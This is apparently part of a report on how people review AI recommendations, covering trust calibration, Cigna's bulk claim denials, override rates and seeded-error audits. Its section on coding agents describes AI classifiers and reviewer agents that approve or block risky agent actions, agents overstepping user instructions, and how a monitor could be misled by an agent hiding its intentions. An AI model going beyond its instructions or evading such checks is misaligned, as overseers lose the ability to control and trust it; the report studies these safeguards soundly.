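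The researchers measured each kind of error with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the error was more common than the correct response and below 1 if it was less common.

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: gave up a right answer, against keeping it | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| AI right: kept a wrong answer, against switching | about 0.5 | about 6 |

A high-confidence label made participants accept more advice, whether it was right or wrong. They gave up more right answers when the AI was wrong and kept fewer wrong answers when it was right. With well-calibrated labels, right advice always came with high confidence and wrong advice with low confidence, so participants made fewer errors of both kinds. They could have achieved this just by following the labels, without working out for themselves which advice was right.

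The well-calibrated labels in the experiment separated right answers from wrong ones every time. Calibration does not normally require this, since scores can match a system's average accuracy without showing which answers are wrong. The 20-point gain is therefore close to the most that a confidence label could achieve with these puzzles, and an office should expect less from realistic scores.

Another weakness of the comparison is that every participant saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels, so the researchers were comparing one set of puzzles with another. If right answers happened to be easier to recognise on the puzzles with well-calibrated labels, some of the gain came from the puzzles. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend random ordering in future studies. The 18-point difference is probably too large to come entirely from the choice of puzzles,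 but exactly how much the labels contributed is uncertain.

### Cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries who received the same kind of advice. To make the two groups similar, the study included only members of the public who were at most 25 years old and had attended university.

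Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or to an enemy. In most trials they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The analysis of errors covers only the easier trials with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

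| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the analysis | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Rejected right advice, as coded | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

On these figures, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did but rejected right advice about as often. Because of what the percentages count, they don't show that either group was far more prone to reject right advice than to follow wrong advice, although they seem to.

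Both figures are shares of all the trials in the analysis, including those in which the advice was correct. Using only the trials with wrong advice and adjusting for differences between participants, Kahn and colleagues estimate that the public followed wrong advice 18.2% of the time and cadets 8.3%. These estimates are better measures of automation bias.

The figures for rejecting right advice have a more serious problem. The AI was right in about half of the trials, so 45% of all trials would mean that people rejected right advice about 90% of the time, which is very unlikely. The researchers counted participants as following advice only if they switched to it, and the number of trials suggests that the analysis included every easy trial with AI advice, even those where the advice agreed with the participant. The 45% therefore seems to include many people who had already given the right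 answer and kept it when the AI agreed.

The two groups could then have similar rates even if one accepts correction more readily. Suppose each group receives right advice in 100 trials. In one group, 80 first answers are already right, and people accept the correction in half of the other 20 trials. In the other group, 60 first answers are right, and people accept the correction in a quarter of the other 40. Both groups keep their first answer in 90 trials, although the first group accepts correction twice as often when it is wrong. The cadets were in fact better at the task, with 77% right in the practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public.

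Differences in first answers can't explain why the cadets followed wrong advice less often. If cadets were more often right at first, wrong advice contradicted them more often and gave them more chances to switch to a wrong answer. But the reason for their advantage is unclear. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, by which time many more people had used a chatbot and perhaps seen it make mistakes. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap in time hardly matters, because recognising an aircraft requires no knowledge of AI. That is true of the first answer, but the decision to switch depends on what people expect of an AI. The cadets had also chosen a military career, received training in AI and volunteered for the study, and 72% were men, compared with 43% of the public sample.

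The researchers also describe the cadets as better calibrated because they paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. Cadets switched in 8.5% of trials when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when testing was supposedly still under way. The public switched equally often in both cases. Trusting a well-tested adviser more is sensible, but both advisers were equally accurate in this experiment, so the cadets' caution towards the less-tested one couldn't help them tell right advice from wrong.

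### What becomes of the single scale?

Kahn and colleagues conclude that following wrong advice and rejecting right advice need separate remedies, because the cadets did better than the public on the first and no worse on the second. If the two failures were opposite ends of a single scale, anyone who followed less wrong advice would also reject more right advice. But their data are weak evidence for separate remedies because of how they counted rejections. The cadets may have rejected right advice less often than the public, which would fit a single scale even worse, or more often, which would fit it well.

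The logic puzzles are a better test because the researchers measured each error only in cases where it could happen. Changing from low to high confidence reduced one error and increased the other, as a single scale predicts. Changing from miscalibrated to well-calibrated labels reduced both, which no movement along the scale could do. The court study had a similar result. Students with the assistant caught slightly more of the defects that should have blocked a judgment and wrongly rejected fewer sound cases.

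Some of the tournament results do fit the scale. Gor and colleagues found that some of the strongest quiz teams relied on the AI too little and some of the weakest too much, while middling teams struck the best balance. One would expect this pattern if strong players overrate their own answers and weak players underrate theirs. There were only nine teams, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

The scale therefore describes how readily people accept advice when the information in front of them stays the same. To reduce both errors, an office needs a way to tell wrong recommendations from right ones, or caseworkers who can do so unaided.

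### Does calibration cause better decisions?

The way researchers measure calibrated trust can make it look beneficial. If they define well-calibrated people as those who accept right advice and reject wrong advice, such people will make more correct decisions by definition. Fregosi and colleagues report a score for appropriate reliance of 0.47 with well-calibrated labels and 0.25 with miscalibrated ones, but the score mostly counts correct final answers, so it largely repeats the accuracy result. Testing whether calibrated trust improves decisions requires a separate measure of trust, such as how likely a caseworker thinks each recommendation is to be right, recorded before anyone knows the outcome.

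The puzzle experiment is still the best evidence of a causal effect, because the researchers controlled the labels. People did better when the labels gave them reason to trust right answers more than wrong ones. But they responded to accurate and misleading labels in much the same way, so the experiment doesn't show that they could judge the AI themselves. A caseworker who follows such labels does well only while the labels are accurate.

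Other evidence concerns whether people who already have relevant skill or knowledge make better reviewers. The gains that Vaccaro and colleagues found where people outperformed the AI suggest that knowing the subject helps people decide when to trust it. Yet skill at answering questions did not predict how well the quiz teams used their AI systems. Among the cadets and the public, neither practice scores nor knowledge of AI significantly predicted who followed wrong advice after the researchers controlled for which group people belonged to. Picking the best caseworkers to review an AI may therefore help less than expected, although quiz questions and aircraft silhouettes differ greatly from casework.

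Practice may help. When the AI systems in the tournament disagreed, teams' success in picking the right answer rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the rounds. Players learned about the systems by watching them answer, which is closer to how a caseworker would develop calibrated trust than following a label. However, the question themes and each team's AI systems also changed between rounds, and there was no comparison group without this experience. Players also found out quickly whether an answer was right, which caseworkers often don't.

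### When there is no right answer to match

All of these experiments had an answer key. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) argue that many real decisions have no single correct answer to check against, and that calibrated trust is then the wrong goal. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail as a storm approaches. An AI tool correctly identifies the left path as shorter and recommends it for that reason. She takes it, finds no shelter, slips in the rain and is injured. Her trust in the tool matched its accuracy, but the length of the path was not what mattered. She might have done better to turn back, which the tool never suggested.

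Benk and Sokol argue that trust can be said to match reliability only under three conditions. Someone must be able to say when the system is right. The standard for "right" must stay the same, although an AI adviser can change what a person wants while she is using it. And the options must be settled in advance, so that she only has to decide whether to accept the recommendation. Decision theorists call problems that meet such conditions small-world problems. In a large-world problem, people don't know all the options or their possible consequences, and they may still be working out their goals. Benk and Sokol say that researchers often turn large-world problems into small-world ones to study them.

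This is the strongest objection to calibrated trust as a goal, because better measurement would not resolve it. A caseworker could know exactly how often a system is right about whether a family qualifies for a flat without knowing whether the family would be better off waiting for one near the children's school.

But Benk and Sokol accept that calibrated trust is useful when a problem is well defined. Much of what reviewers check is well defined, such as whether a debt is past the legal time limit or a family's income is above the threshold. People get these decisions wrong often enough to make better calibration worthwhile.

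Their alternative, AI systems that help people identify their goals and options, also requires calibrated trust. A hiker who used such a tool would depend on it to mention turning back, and a caseworker would depend on it to mention the flat near the school. Either of them could place too much trust in an incomplete list. A list of options is harder to score than a yes/no answer, but an experienced colleague can often say what is missing.

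An office can accept the objection and still use calibrated trust for part of the work. It can test how well caseworkers catch the system's errors about income, dates and documents, where it can establish the right answer. When a caseworker decides what to offer the family, the office can check that she considered the alternatives and what the family wanted, regardless of whether she followed the system's recommendation.

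## How does human review turn into approval without review?

Researchers decide how many cases people see in an experiment and how long they have for each. In an office, this depends on managers and rising caseloads, which can leave so little time that even a reviewer with well-calibrated trust can't check anything. She may end up giving blanket approval, which means routinely approving AI outputs without examining them. Each step towards this can be reasonable for the person who takes it, even if the result is bad for the people the decisions affect.

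### Seconds per case

A caseworker with 400 files to review in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, if she takes no breaks and does nothing else. She might use that time to compare the income on a payslip with the income on the form. With 4,000 files she has about seven seconds for each, enough to read the applicant's name and the recommendation. The court staff described earlier spend about four minutes on each default judgment, so each of them could review at most 120 in a day.

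### What a check is worth

A check is valuable only when the system is wrong and the reviewer notices. With *a* for the system's accuracy, *c* for the catch rate and *L* for the loss from one missed error, the average value is:

value of a check = (1 − *a*) × *c* × *L*

Suppose the system is wrong on 1% of files, the caseworker catches 40% of its errors, and each missed error costs $50. A check is then worth $0.20, or 24 seconds of her time if she earns $30 an hour. A check that took the full 72 seconds would cost three times what it was worth. If a missed error costs $500, the check is worth $2, or four minutes.

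Even this figure overstates the benefit, because the formula ignores false overrides. If each one also costs $50 and she reverses just four in every 1,000 correct recommendations, the loss is about $0.20 per file, which cancels the benefit.

A very quick check can still pay for itself. Seven seconds cost about six cents, so when a missed error costs $50, the reviewer needs to catch only 12% of the errors to break even. She might manage that if the errors are obvious, such as a rent of £8,000 instead of £800, but probably not if they are on page six of an attachment.

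The value of a check also varies between files. Where the system is wrong 10% of the time, the same check is worth $2 even if a missed error costs only $50. An office that knows which files are risky can therefore get much more value from the same hours of review.

### Whose loss counts

The $50 and $500 losses could come from the same mistake. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs the office $50 in handling a complaint and costs the family $450 in lost support. An office that counts only its own loss will pay for 24 seconds of checking, but counting the family's loss as well would justify four minutes. The family would want the caseworker to take as long as she needs, because they don't pay for her time.

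The caseworker has different reasons to skip a check. She earns the same either way, but a five-minute check takes as long as processing about four files, and her manager can see the backlog the same afternoon. The family might complain months later, and she might never hear about it. It can therefore be rational for her to skip a check even when it would be well worth the time for the office and the family together.

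An employer can profit from errors that its reviewers miss. If an insurer wrongly refuses to pay for a $350 test and the patient doesn't appeal, whoever funds the plan keeps the $350. Finding the mistake would take the reviewer's time and mean paying for the test. Fines, lawsuits and angry customers may offset this gain, but only if someone discovers the error.

### How review wears away

A benefits office could end up approving everything without anyone deciding to stop reviewing. At first, each caseworker might get 100 files a day, which leaves nearly five minutes per file. The system seems to work well, so the office takes on more applications without hiring, and each caseworker's load rises to 400 files a day, which leaves just over a minute per file.

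At a 1% error rate, four of those 400 daily recommendations are wrong. A caseworker who catches 40% of the errors finds about eight in a five-day week. If she starts to skim and her catch rate falls to 5%, she finds about one. To her, and to a manager who counts reported errors, the system seems to have improved, which seems to justify skimming even more.

Speed targets also encourage approval without review, because a manager can easily count finished files every day but not missed errors. Defaults can have the same effect, such as when the system fills in the decision or offers a button that approves a whole page of files. *The autonomy paradox* (2026), an opinion piece by the technology executive Tony Bader for the World Economic Forum, describes how deference becomes routine when the recommendation is clear, the deadline is close and a challenge takes extra work. The emissions experiment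 described earlier supports his point about extra work.

Finally, a missed error may have no consequences for anyone at the office. A family who receive too much money are unlikely to report it, and a family who receive nothing may not know that the decision was wrong. A caseworker who reads every file carefully therefore gets no credit for it and has the worst performance figures on the team.

This is a reconstruction, because the evidence for each step comes from different workplaces, though one of them had most elements of the sequence at once.

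### Bulk denials at Cigna

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation of Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, based on internal documents and interviews with former staff. Cigna used a system called PxDx to compare each claim with a list of the diagnoses for which it considered a test or treatment acceptable, and to flag mismatches for denial. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Former employees said Cigna's doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said signing 50 took ten seconds.

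The documents showed that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year. Even if she had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, she would have had less than ten seconds per claim, so she could not have read the files, regardless of how Cigna calculated its average. Every month, Cigna sent its doctors a scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had handled.

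The economics resemble the $50 example. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, in which a nurse and a doctor looked at the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Many claims were for about that much, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay them. According to a 2014 company presentation, Cigna was paying every claim for one nerve-damage test without review. By adding the test to the PxDx list, it expected to deny more than 17,800 additional claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial.

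Cigna had therefore already been paying claims for these tests without reading them when it began to deny some of them in bulk, also unread. The plans had borne the cost of claims paid by mistake, but patients bore the cost of wrongful denials unless they appealed, which Cigna estimated only 5% would do.

Cigna said it was "incorrect" that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said the PxDx system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings and kept nobody from getting care, since the reviews took place after treatment. The former executive who developed PxDx defended it as a cheap way to refuse claims that Cigna was entitled to refuse, and said lower costs benefit everyone.

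The speed of the denials doesn't show how many were wrong. ProPublica did not report an error rate, but it described one mistake in detail. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a patient's vitamin D deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor reviewed his case individually but upheld the refusal because his records showed no *earlier* deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

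ProPublica later reported figures from a congressional committee's letter to Cigna. In the company's Medicare Advantage plans, which cover mostly older people, patients appealed about one in five refusals to authorise a procedure, and about 80% of the appealed refusals were overturned. Those decisions did not go through PxDx. People with a strong case are also more likely to appeal, so the share of all refusals that were wrong was probably well below 80%.

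Patients sued Cigna in July 2023, and Cigna asked the court to dismiss the case. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled on that request in March 2025 in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Under California law, only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary. Cigna argued that its doctors did make the decisions. The judge was not persuaded, writing that if the patients' account was true, the algorithm denied the claims, and doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each claim could not even oversee the algorithm.

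As Courthouse News explained, a judge at this stage asks only whether the plaintiffs have stated a plausible claim, so the ruling is not a finding that Cigna broke the law. Three of the six plaintiffs could not challenge the use of PxDx because a Cigna medical officer declared that the system had not handled their claims, and they offered no evidence to the contrary. In its formal answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) noted that the judge had also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits. It also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm", but that label has little bearing on whether a doctor examined the claims.

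The other three plaintiffs could still argue that Cigna had breached its duties to them and competed unfairly. By August 2026 two of them were pursuing the case, and lawyers on both sides were still questioning witnesses. Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The plaintiffs planned to ask in October for permission to represent other patients, and the trial was scheduled for November 2027.

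### Permission requests from AI agents

Cigna's doctors approved denials of other people's claims, and software developers now face a similar stream of approval requests for actions on their own computers. These requests come from AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task in many steps, such as editing code, running commands and searching the web. Many agents stop and ask for approval before a step that could do damage.

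According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, people stop paying close attention to what they approve when an agent asks too often, which the company calls approval fatigue. Its coding agent, Claude Code, by default asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file, and users accepted 93% of the requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which Anthropic published in August 2026, put the acceptance rate at 97%.

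A high acceptance rate does not prove carelessness, because most of the commands were probably harmless. Anthropic points out that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, so they do sometimes object. But a developer can reject a plan because she would rather do the job another way, which is seldom a reason to refuse a single command.

Anthropic also ran a direct test. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. It then compared the testers with its "auto mode", in which a separate AI classifier blocks the agent's risky actions.

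| | Testers | Automatic check |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands blocked | 143 (13.6%) | 937 (89%) |
| Blocked by one but not the other | 6 | 800 |

The automatic check missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Having these testers review the commands that the automatic check let through would therefore have added almost no protection.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but Anthropic does not report whether it randomized the timing, and the testers who reached 50 requests may have been less careful from the start. Fatigue can't be the main explanation for the misses, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early on. They may not have understood the commands, or may have seen the requests as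 a formality from the beginning.

Anthropic sells the product that did better in this comparison. The study took place in a test environment, where the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted files, so developers at work might be more careful. On the other hand, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them. The study reports no false overrides by the testers.

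As with the caseworker, it can be rational for a developer to approve requests without reviewing them. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and she catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones when she reviews. She will then stop one dangerous command in about 7,350 requests, which takes ten hours at five seconds per request. That time is well spent if the command would have wiped a company's database, but not if it would have deleted a file that she can restore in a minute.

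Many users get rid of the requests. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that, in an earlier Anthropic study, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and experienced users gave the agent more freedom.

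Experienced users may have learned that the agent can safely be given more freedom, or they may be tired of clicking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. Fifty quick approvals may therefore not be a good reason for a tool to stop asking for permission.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues more broadly that users of agents have to pursue their own goal while also judging whether each step is correct and safe, from information that arrives faster than they can read it. Users cope by taking shortcuts. Experienced developers, for example, assume that an agent will do what its plan says, or that code is correct because it passes its tests. The paper says that "oversight degrades the overseer", because over time users get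 less and less practice in the skills they need to judge the agent's work.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training on their approvals could produce agents that write simple, confidently worded plans that are easy to skim, which users would then examine even less.

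*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper with no new experiment. Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They say a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as it works. This distinction is fair, but the other evidence they cite doesn't measure how well anyone reviews an agent. It consists of developers' own accounts and brain recordings of people writing essays with AI. Anthropic's experiment does measure how well people review an agent, and it supports the paper's claim about inattention within a session. It can't show whether months of approving an agent's work erode a developer's skill.

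### When leaving out the review is justified

An organisation can also decide openly that nobody will review certain cases. Such delegation is justified if the organisation has tested the system on similar cases, found the remaining errors acceptable given the harm they do, and sends the cases that need judgement to a person. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends this approach for agents. Human involvement would depend on the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of each action, and approval requirements would relax as an agent demonstrates reliability, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default".

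The main benefit is time. If the caseworker with 400 files could safely leave 360 of them to the system, she would have 12 minutes for each of the other 40 instead of 72 seconds. Whether she would catch more errors depends on how the office picks the 40. If the 400 files contain four errors and she catches 40% of them by skimming everything, she finds 1.6 errors a day. If the 40 files contain three of the four errors and the extra time raises her catch rate to 80%, she finds 2.4. If the office picks the 40 at random, they contain 0.4 errors on average and she finds about 0.3. The office can't rely on the system's confidence alone to pick them, since a language model's confidence can be about as high when it is wrong as when it is right.

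*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI replaced most permission requests from its coding agent, Codex, with a second AI agent that approves or refuses risky steps. The paper illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what the agent can change. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user. The reviewing agent approved 713 of them and refused seven. After the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

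The user can give three requests far more attention than 720, but the arrangement depends on the reviewing agent's accuracy. In tests with artificial cases, the reviewing agent refused 90.3% of actions in which an agent overstepped its instructions, for example by deleting data, and 99.3% of those in which hostile text had hijacked the agent. It also approved 99.1% of the real requests that users had approved. This last figure shows that the reviewing agent rarely blocks requests that users approve, but some of those approvals may have been wrong, because users may not have read every request.

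Trębacz and colleagues warn that their own testers misled the reviewing agent. It also can't see inside the sandbox, and an agent that hid its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless. Anthropic reports a similar weakness in an early version of its automatic check, which missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real actions in which Claude Code had gone beyond what the user wanted. With a sample this small, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

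Whether such a miss rate is acceptable depends on what the check replaces. Anthropic considers the check a large improvement for users who had switched off permission requests, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviewed each action carefully. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. Limits set in advance also matter. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, describes users who define an agent's task, constraints and permissions before it starts, because a small mistake by a fast agent can spread across several systems.

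Automating approvals can also be justified where automating denials is not. Cigna said its system let it automatically approve claims with correct diagnosis codes. That is easy to defend, because a plan that pays a few unnecessary claims bears the loss itself and saves the cost of reviewing them. Automatic denials require much stronger evidence that the system is right, because the loss falls on patients, who did not choose to skip the review. Some laws also require a person to make the decision, however accurate the system is.

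### Evidence that would tell them apart

Justified delegation and blanket approval can look the same from outside, since in both cases nobody reads most of the files. Either can produce a low override rate and few complaints. For example, if only 5% of wrongly refused patients appealed, 1,000 wrongful refusals would produce 50 appeals.

An office that has delegated properly should be able to produce test results from before it stopped reviewing. The test should have used files like those the system now handles, measured the error rate separately for each kind of file, and compared the system's recommendations with the judgments of people who had not seen them. A vendor's average accuracy on other offices' files would not be enough. For PxDx, independent doctors would have to review the full patient records for a random sample of denials.

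The office should also keep testing a random sample of the files that caseworkers don't read. If it examines 300 of these and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. It should test a sample of the files it sends to caseworkers too. If the system is wrong no more often on those than on the rest, the office is choosing files for review no better than it would at random.

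The records should also match what happened. Under justified delegation, the office discloses that the system decided 360 files, and its logs show that caseworkers opened the other 40. Under blanket approval, the office falsely records that a person reviewed all 400. The patient with the vitamin D deficiency received a letter signed by a doctor who, according to former employees' account of the process, would never have opened his file.

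Finally, delegation should be reversible. When the rules for housing support change, or the supplier updates the system, the earlier test results may no longer apply. An office that relied on those results would go back to reviewing the affected files until it had new test results. If staff keep approving files at the same speed in the week after such a change, they probably stopped reading for some other reason than the test results.

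## What does an override rate reveal?

An override rate is easy to collect because the software already stores what it recommended and what the reviewer decided. On its own, it reveals little about the quality of the review. The caseworker in the worked example overrode 49 of 1,000 recommendations on strong suspicion and got 931 files right. If she had picked 49 files at random, she would have got about 861 right, and her override rate would still have been 4.9%. With a system that is right 90% of the time, 49 overrides could result in anywhere from 851 right decisions, if all of them are mistakes, to 949, if all of them correct errors.

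### Four offices, two override rates

Suppose four offices each handle 1,000 files. The figures are invented.

| Office | System right | Errors caught | Correct recommendations reversed | Override rate | Final decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent system, careful reviewers | 995 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 995 | 0.5% | 996 |
| Weaker system, blanket approval | 900 | 5 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 0.5% | 905 |
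| Poor system, capable reviewers | 700 | 240 of 300 | 60 of 700 | 30% | 880 |
| Good system, averse reviewers | 980 | 12 of 20 | 288 of 980 | 30% | 704 |

An override rate of 0.5% could mean that the system makes almost no errors or that nobody is checking its decisions. A rate of 30% could mean that reviewers are correcting a bad system's errors or overriding a good system's correct decisions. If both offices accepted every AI decision, the one with averse reviewers would get 276 more files right, and the one with the poor system would get 180 fewer right.

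A steady override rate is not reassuring either, because it can hide a change in the tool. *Risk Assessment as Policy* examines a tool that advised US immigration officers on whether to detain people. After June 2017 the tool no longer recommended release, so it recommended detention much more often. Officers became only slightly more likely to override a recommendation to detain, and their supervisors became more likely to overrule the officers who did.

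### Dismissed drug alerts

Hospitals have long counted overrides of drug alerts. When a doctor enters a prescription, the software may show an alert that the drug interacts badly with another one the patient takes. The doctor can then change the order or override the alert.

*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, calls override rates above 90% for drug interaction alerts a robust finding across health systems. At a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, doctors overrode 6,551 of 7,098 such alerts (92.2%) in 2020, according to *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari, 2023).

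The doctors' most common reasons for overriding the software's advice were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). If they did so, about three in five of the recorded overrides were partial acceptances rather than the wholesale rejections they appear to be. However, the doctors may have clicked whichever reason closed the window fastest.

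Recorded acceptances can mislead too. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, many physicians who had apparently accepted an alert later prescribed the same thing again, so the researchers counted an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override. A hospital that looked only at the first click would have counted these cases as acceptances.

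Clinicians are right to dismiss some alerts every time. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes one that was meant to prompt staff to check a patient's medicines on admission to hospital. It also fired by accident when an outpatient clinician opened the patient's record.

Someone has to examine individual cases to find out whether overrides are right. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined overrides at primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, where staff overrode about 60% of 24,849 interaction alerts from 2009 to 2011. The study sampled eight random overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode most often. Even in this group, reviewers judged 338 of the 496 overrides (68.2%) appropriate. But the other 158 included 34 that raised the risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug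 reaction, and 26 that raised the risk of heart damage.

Frequent overriding can do harm even when most of it is justified. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that repeated false alerts can turn overriding into a habit, so that clinicians overlook the true ones. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) cites a medical centre where reviewers later classified 92% of alerts as clinically insignificant. With 100 such alerts, a doctor who correctly dismissed only the 92 insignificant ones would have the same override rate as a doctor who dismissed all eight important alerts and 84 of the others.

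### Override accuracy

The 68.2% in the Harvard study is an override accuracy, which is the share of overrides that are right. The caseworker who overrides on strong suspicion has an override accuracy of 82% (40 of 49), compared with 10% if she picks files at random. For yes/no decisions, the override rate and override accuracy together show how much the review adds:

gain over accepting everything = override rate × (2 × override accuracy − 1)

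For the caseworker, this is 4.9% × 0.63, or about 3.1 percentage points, which matches her 31 extra correct decisions. If she picks files at random, the same formula gives a loss of 3.9 points.

Override accuracy doesn't show how many errors a reviewer missed. A reviewer whose only override in 1,000 files is correct has an override accuracy of 100%, even if she leaves 99 errors in place. To estimate her catch rate, the office also has to check a sample of the files she accepted.

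Estimating a reviewer's catch rate precisely takes a lot of checking. In the example, 60 of the reviewer's 951 accepted files are wrong. An auditor who rechecked 100 of them at random would find about six errors, which is consistent with a true error rate anywhere from about 2% to 13%, so the reviewer might have missed as few as 21 errors or as many as 120. Since she caught 40, her catch rate could be anything from 25% to 66%.

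### How many seeded cases are enough?

Seeded cases are a more direct way to measure the catch rate. The office places files with known errors in the queue, counts how many the reviewers catch, and withdraws the files before they affect anyone. If *n* is the number of seeded errors, the 95% interval is roughly:

*c* ± 1.96 × √(*c*(1 − *c*)/*n*)

| Seeded errors | Caught | Approximate 95% interval |
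|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12 (40%) | 23% to 57% |
| 100 | 40 (40%) | 30% to 50% |
| 370 | 148 (40%) | 35% to 45% |

With 30 seeded errors, the estimated catch rate could be off by roughly 17 points. That is precise enough to rule out a catch rate of 5% or 90%, but not to show whether a training course helped. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 20%, the office would need about 80 seeded errors before the change and 80 after. The dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment worked like seeded cases, and with 1,053 of them, the 13.6% catch rate is accurate to about two points. But each tester saw only one, so the results cannot be used to rate individual testers.

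The office can't just plant hundreds of errors. A caseworker who reviews 400 files a day sees about 8,000 a month, of which 80 are wrong if the system's error rate is 1%. Adding 100 seeded errors would more than double the number she sees, and people miss a smaller share of what they are looking for when it is more common, so the test would overstate her usual catch rate. Giving ten caseworkers ten seeded errors each would provide the same 100 with much less distortion. But it would give only a rough estimate of each caseworker's catch rate, since catching four out of ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 12% to 74%.

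The planted errors should also resemble real ones. In the emissions experiment, participants corrected mistyped figures far more often than figures that broke the rules. An office that planted only typing errors would badly overestimate its catch rate.

The queue also needs cases with known correct recommendations, because a reviewer can catch every seeded error by overriding everything. False overrides are harder to measure because they are rarer. If caseworkers reverse 3 of 300 known correct recommendations, the true rate could be from about 0.2% to 2.9%. In an office with 10,000 correct recommendations a month, that range is about 20 to 290 false overrides.

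Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast checklists with empirical tests of whether overseers detect and correct wrong outputs. Checklists are easy to use, but a review process that doesn't work can still pass one. Empirical tests need expert staff, and the results may not apply in another setting or after a system update. Offices that make similar decisions with the same software could reduce the work by sharing a set of test cases, as long as reviewers don't learn to recognise them.

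### An accidental test in child welfare

A software fault once created something close to a seeded test in real work. Staff at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20. The county later discovered that the tool had miscalculated some inputs, so some scores were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used 11,802 referrals to examine how staff had responded.

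The calls with the highest predicted risk carried a "mandatory" label, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip investigating them. Staff investigated 66% of the labelled calls, an override rate of 34%. They investigated 57% of the calls that were wrongly labelled because of the fault, an override rate of 43%. The 34% includes these wrongly labelled calls, so staff must have overridden correct labels less than 34% of the time. Staff therefore distinguished wrong labels from correct ones to some extent, but they still followed most of the wrong ones.

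Staff did better when the displayed score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile. After investigation, more than half of the families with underestimated scores were accepted for services, compared with 15% of the others.

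In this study, a wrong score is one that differs from what the tool should have displayed. The correct score could still have been a poor guide to whether a child was in danger. Staff also may not have noticed the errors. They would also have investigated more of the underestimated cases if they had ignored the score and decided from the call and the county's records.

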